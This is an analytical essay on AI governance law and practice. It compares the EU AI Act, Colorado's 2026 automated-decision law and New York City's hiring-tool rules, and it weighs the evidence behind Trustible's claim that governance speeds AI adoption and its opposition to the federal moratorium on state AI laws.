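With little federal AI law to follow, companies have had to look to state laws. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, which Trustible had opposed in a newsletter that May. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a proposal that Congress could pass to override state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

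The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act. A federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed to the replacement, since Colorado businesses had their own objections to the 2024 act.

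Colorado's change to its AI law is a useful test of Kierce's advice. The 2024 act imposed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. The new law requires notices, explanations, correction of personal data, human review and records. A company that had listed its AI uses, given each an owner and set up a way for people to challenge decisions would still be able to use most of that work, while one that had prepared only the documents named in the old act would have lost much of its work.

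The federal effort has not stopped the states. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still told members of the privacy association IAPP to expect both Colorado's law and new California rules on automated decisions to take effect on 1 January 2027. The two differ a good deal. California exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. California also requires a business to offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a human, with some exceptions for hiring, whereas Colorado has no opt-out.

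### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose an employer with offices in Dublin, Denver and New York City buys software that scores and ranks job applications. A recruiter reads the ranking and decides whom to interview. All three places regulate such software, but the main duties have taken effect only in New York.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the EU duties will apply to it from 2 December 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output is more than a trivial factor in an employment decision and affects the result, including by ranking people. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, since July 2023.

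| Control | EU AI Act | Colorado | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | Tell them the system helps to make the decision | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough | At least 10 business days before use |
| Human oversight | Trained staff with authority over the system | Human review of a rejection on request, where commercially reasonable | No general duty |
| Explanation of a rejection | On request, for decisions with serious effects | Within 30 days, without a request | None |
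| Records | Logs for at least six months | Three years after each decision | Published summary of the latest audit |
| Documents from the vendor | Instructions for use | Intended uses, limits, training data categories, notice of major updates | None |
| Bias testing | Vendor examines its data for bias | None required | Independent audit every year |
| Conformity assessment | Vendor completes it before sale | None | None |

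A shared programme works well for the first five rows. The employer could send every applicant one notice, at least ten business days ahead, that meets all three places' requirements. It could train recruiters once, to Colorado's standard, which requires reviewers to consider the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply default to the system's output. Colorado's requirement that vendors announce major updates would also help the offices in Dublin and New York if the contract extends it to them.

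Following the strictest version of each duty does not always work, though. Keeping records for three years meets Colorado's requirement, but EU data-protection law limits how long an employer may keep a rejected applicant's details. The programme can use one deletion procedure everywhere, with a different retention period for each place.

Human oversight has a different legal effect in each place. The EU requires it, and an employer that provides it must still meet its other duties. In California, a tool falls outside the new rules if a person who understands its output reviews that output with other relevant information and has the authority to decide. New York's law may not apply if the recruiter gives the score less weight than other criteria. Colorado's law still covers a tool when a recruiter is involved, as long as the ranking affects the result. An employer can train recruiters the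 same way everywhere, but it needs a lawyer to work out the legal effect of that training in each place.

The two remaining rows each apply mostly to one law. A vendor of hiring software can carry out the EU conformity assessment without an outside body. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers the product in an EU database. The employer only has to check that the vendor has done this, unless the employer's own changes to the software have made it the provider. A Colorado or New York file cannot replace the assessment, although some of the test results in those files could support it.

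For New York's bias audit, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects, or the share who score above the median, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer may publish that figure and keep using the tool, but the figure would be useful evidence for a rejected woman's discrimination claim. An internal risk assessment cannot replace the audit, because the auditor must be independent.

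The employer might want to run the same calculation in Dublin, where the law does not require it. EU law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data and strictly limits its use. The Omnibus now lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The employer therefore needs a separate legal justification to run in Dublin a calculation that is compulsory in another of its offices.

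Colorado is the most urgent of the three. The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and has until 1 January, the day the law takes effect, to adopt final ones. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked for at least 12 more months. Writing on its behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which does not bind future decisions. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations want stronger rules. Until 2030, the law will usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

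Colorado's law voids clauses in vendor contracts that make one party cover the other's liability for its own part in discrimination through an automated decision. An employer that relied on such a clause would have to reassess the tool it bought. The provision is easy to overlook because it concerns the contract, which a questionnaire organised around the six shared requirements might never prompt anyone to read.

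## Whether governance speeds up the adoption of AI

Kierce's third position is that governance helps an organisation use more AI. In the CHAI interview, Kierce advised health systems not to "view governance as a bottleneck" and to treat it as "an enabler". Kierce has not set out the argument step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. Organisations hold back AI that they do not trust.
2. A structured review separates the serious risks from the minor ones.
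3. Once the risks are sorted, managers can make clear decisions, and more uses go live.
4. Governance therefore raises adoption.

Most organisations have started using AI without waiting for trust. In March, Gartner (2026) reported that the share deploying AI had risen from two in five in 2024 to four in five. But in September, Gartner (2026) found that only 22% had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. The first premise is therefore a more plausible explanation for why organisations stop at a few uses than for why they have none. Even then, poor data or disappointing tools could hold them back as much as distrust does.

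"Adoption" could also mean more approved uses, faster approval or better business results, and governance might lead to one without the others. A hospital with 40 approved uses of AI instead of 20 has adopted more of it, even if each approval took as long as before and none of the tools saved money.

### More uses

Kierce told CHAI that organisations with structured governance "often dramatically increase the number of use cases they're able to deploy", but gave no figures.

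Trustible could probably produce some evidence from its customers' records, but it would have to count carefully, because a governance programme begins by listing the AI already in use. Suppose a hospital knows of 30 uses, then finds and approves 50 more while building its inventory. Its official total would rise from 30 to 80 without anyone adopting anything new.

The closest outside evidence concerns what Gartner calls AI maturity. Gartner (2024) rated 9% of surveyed organisations as mature and said that these deployed many more use cases and kept them running longer. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of high-maturity organisations kept AI projects going for at least three years, compared with 20% of low-maturity ones. But governance is only one part of maturity. In the later survey, 91% of leaders from high-maturity organisations had appointed a dedicated head of AI, and almost 60% had centralised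 their AI strategy, data and infrastructure along with governance. Any of these could explain why their projects lasted longer.

It is also unclear whether governance or adoption comes first. According to the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025*, which IAPP produced with Credo AI, nearly 90% of organisations that used AI were working on governance, but only 30% of those not yet using it were. The 30% may be building governance first, as Kierce would advise. But the higher rate among organisations using AI fits just as well with their adopting AI first and then finding they need to govern it.

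### Faster approval

More specifically, governance teams could speed up adoption by following Gamino-Cheong's advice to match AI risks to existing privacy and security protections. Teams often don't recognise those protections as safeguards, which makes their intake forms slower to complete. Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that a team worried about twenty risks may find, after matching them, that only two or three still need attention. The team can then reuse the matches for the next proposal.

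This is believable, and a buyer could test it on a few old proposals, but it depends on the matches being right. A hospital's access controls may well deal with the risk that an outsider reads a transcript, but they do nothing about the risk that a transcript leaves out an allergy. A team under pressure to shorten its list of risks could cross off both.

Carahsoft resells Trustible's software to government agencies. Its *How Trustible Helps Agencies Get AI Governance Done, Starting Day One* claims that the time needed to put a new use of AI to work falls "from weeks or days to hours", but cites no study to support this. Gartner's *Client Story*, a marketing page, similarly claims that companies that can prove their governance make decisions 80% faster, and does not explain how this was measured.

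Both claims also omit what the process is faster than. An organisation with no review can start using a tool the same day, and no governance software will beat that. The fair comparison is with slow review, and there is some evidence that slow review is common. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, which uses a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners at large companies, calls governance "the biggest barrier to organization-wide AI transformation" and attributes this to manual reviews and central approval boards. Zapier sells automation software, so it has a commercial interest in criticising manual work. But Gartner analysts Gulzar and Davies (2026) give similar advice in *Make Better and Faster AI Decisions Through Just-Enough Governance*, where they recommend moving away from centralised command and control.

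Kierce would probably agree with all of this, having said that traditional governance processes do not scale. The claim that governance speeds up adoption then means only that well-designed governance is quicker than badly designed governance. It is also hard to disprove. In 2024 Kierce said that governance could speed up adoption if "done correctly", so whenever a programme slows a company down, a defender can say the company did it wrong.

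### Better business results

Kierce told the Responsible AI Institute in March 2024 that, according to a recent Gartner report, 46% of organisations with AI governance frameworks had seen revenue rise and 30% had seen costs fall.

Kierce did not name the report. The most likely source is the survey "AI Governance Frameworks For Responsible AI", listed in *One-Minute Insights*, a series of short polls of Gartner's online community. Gartner asked how organisations were developing frameworks and what benefits and challenges they had experienced. *The Future of AI Governance*, a blog post by Winks (2024) for the data company Atlan, describes what appears to be the same survey. Gartner surveyed 200 IT and data leaders in early 2023, of whom 12% had a dedicated AI governance framework and 55% had none.

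At most 90 of the 200 organisations therefore had any framework, and 46% of 90 is about 41. If Gartner asked only the 24 with a dedicated framework, the 46% would be 11 organisations.

Neither Kierce nor Winks gives the exact question Gartner asked. If Gartner asked people to pick the benefits of their framework from a list, the answers are opinions, some of them probably from the people who had set the framework up. If it asked whether revenue had risen, the figure needs to be compared with the figure for companies without a framework, because revenue will have risen at many of them too. The survey was also done only a few months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies had any experience of governing generative AI.

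A newer survey of 360 people, which Gartner (2025) ran in May and June 2025, at least compares organisations with one another. It found that organisations that regularly assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to get high value from generative AI as those that did not. Organisations that bought governance products from vendors were 1.9 times as likely to report higher value. In these figures, regular assessment is more closely tied to good results than buying governance products is, though some organisations will have done both.

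Part of this result is circular. Gartner counts "safely expand rollouts" as a governance practice and gives it the largest multiple, 3.3, for organisations that can extend generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users, but those organisations have already adopted more AI. Kjell Carlsson, the Gartner analyst who presented the survey, was more careful than Kierce. He said that some governance practices only reduce risk and help with legal compliance, while others also add value.

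Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* has a similar problem. It reports a 2026 survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton and quotes the view that leaders who invested in governance move faster because they have "the confidence to scale". But the revenue figures next to the quotation compare companies by how far along they are with AI, rather than by their investment in governance. Of the companies furthest along, 58% reported revenue growth from AI, against 15% of those still running pilots. Companies that were only testing AI would probably have earned less from it anyway.

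### Who can afford it

Successful companies may have more to spend on governance. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that organisations with successful AI projects invested up to four times as much in data quality, governance, staff and managing change as those with poor results. Gartner measured investment as a percentage of revenue, so company size alone does not explain the gap. But a company whose first AI projects did well will find it easier to get money for all four areas, and the figure doesn't separate governance from the other three.

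Reviews also delay projects and block some of them. Kierce could reply that a bad incident reduces adoption more than a rejection does, because it can lead a board to freeze every AI project. That is reasonable, though none of these surveys measures it. However, selling governance mainly as a way to adopt more AI is risky. If a hospital judges its committee by how many uses it approves, the committee has a reason to approve a dangerous diagnostic tool, when its job is to refuse such a tool even though that lowers adoption.

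The cost problem is worst for small firms. If a risk-management plan costs $30,000 to write, a firm with three uses of AI pays $10,000 per use, while a bank with 300 pays $100. Laws can add to the cost. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* describes state bills that would require both such a plan and a separate impact assessment for every covered use, and only some states would exempt small businesses. Gartner projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%, which is worth most to companies that already spend a lot on compliance.

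A small firm can respond by doing less. It can keep a short list, make one person responsible and properly review only the uses that could hurt somebody. This may well be enough, but little of the evidence on business results covers such firms. Gartner's 2025 survey of generative AI value left out organisations with fewer than 250 full-time employees.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Trustible made much the same argument about a whole country. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium. Eight days later the company published the newsletter *Moratorium on AI would have a negative impact on AI adoption* (2025). It is signed only "Trustible team", and Kierce does not seem to have made a public statement on the moratorium.

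Trustible mainly argued that a moratorium could hurt public trust in AI. Congress was unlikely to pass AI rules of its own, it said, so people would have no safeguards they could see and might avoid the technology. It cited an Axios Harris poll in which 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Trustible added that companies would still have to follow foreign laws, and that states might use their general laws to get round the moratorium, which would increase the uncertainty.

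Trustible also argued that most enterprises prefer regulation because it clarifies their liability. It gave no source for this, and there is evidence against it. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce wrote in favour of the moratorium on behalf of hundreds of businesses. Those businesses may have wanted one federal law rather than none, but they did not want the state laws that Trustible was defending.

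Clarifying liability can also increase it. An article in the National Law Review cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers badly hurt innovation in the medical implants made from those polymers. A hospital could lose access to an AI tool if a new law worried its vendor about liability.

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher behind the education company DeepLearning.AI, was disappointed when the moratorium failed. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, Ng (2025) argued that lobbyists find it easiest to get anti-competitive rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood. He argued that a pause would have given regulators time to learn and spared businesses a patchwork of state laws. He conceded that ten years was perhaps too long and suggested a two-year moratorium on only the most problematic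 proposals.

Ng's examples are mostly bills aimed at the developers of AI models, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Ng compared that bill to holding a hammer's maker liable for how someone uses the hammer, and preferred rules on specific applications. Kierce similarly thinks risk depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. Colorado's 2024 act, which regulated uses such as hiring, was closer to what Ng wanted, but the ten-year moratorium would have blocked it along with the bills Ng disliked.

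Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that over 1,000 AI measures were pending in the United States, and warned that they would discourage new businesses, investment and competition. Many of those measures would never become law. Thierer also pointed out that states could still pass rules that did not single out AI, so the moratorium would not have removed every safeguard.

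The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill on 1 July 2025. By then, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general had opposed it, and a five-year compromise had failed. The vote offers little support for Trustible's reasoning. Senator Marsha Blackburn first supported the moratorium but turned against it because it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups. Amba Kak, in AI Now Institute's *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, opposed it partly because companies and consumers were already adopting AI so fast, which is almost the opposite of Trustible's concern.

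### Trust in the law and trust in a company

Like Trustible, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution linked law to adoption. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes him as saying that the adoption of new technologies "depends in part on public trust and confidence". But the trust a law creates works differently from the trust a company gets from its own controls.

A company's controls mainly reassure people inside it. A hospital's chief physician can read the test results for a transcription tool, question its owner and then decide whether to use it. Patients can do none of this, and they have good reason to discount the hospital's assurance that its tool is safe. A law can help because it comes from outside the hospital, also applies to its competitors, and may give patients a way to complain. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* mentions an older Canadian survey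 that found "the more it matters the lower the support for AI". If that still holds, outside rules would do the most to build trust in AI used in medicine, insurance and hiring.

However, public distrust slows adoption only where people can refuse. Job applicants usually can't choose whether an employer ranks them with software, so employers can adopt it even if applicants distrust it. This may be why so many organisations adopted AI between 2024 and early 2026, before Colorado's law on automated decisions had taken effect and while most Americans wanted companies to go slowly.

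Laws do not always create trust, either. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng compares AI with nuclear power and says exaggerated fears led to rules that held the nuclear industry back. Nuclear plants have some of the strictest safety rules of any technology, but many people still don't want to live near one. Also, if a control turns out to be unnecessary, a company can relax it within a week, while a legislature may take years.

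Trustible's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If governance helps companies adopt AI, most of them should want to keep it under a moratorium, and the damage to adoption should be fairly small. Companies that would drop it as soon as the law allowed presumably don't believe it pays for itself. Trustible could answer that companies underrate governance until a law makes them try it, or that only law can reassure the public. Kierce has not given the before-and-after figures needed to support the first answer. The second is an argument for regulation that would hold even if governance didn't speed up approvals at all.
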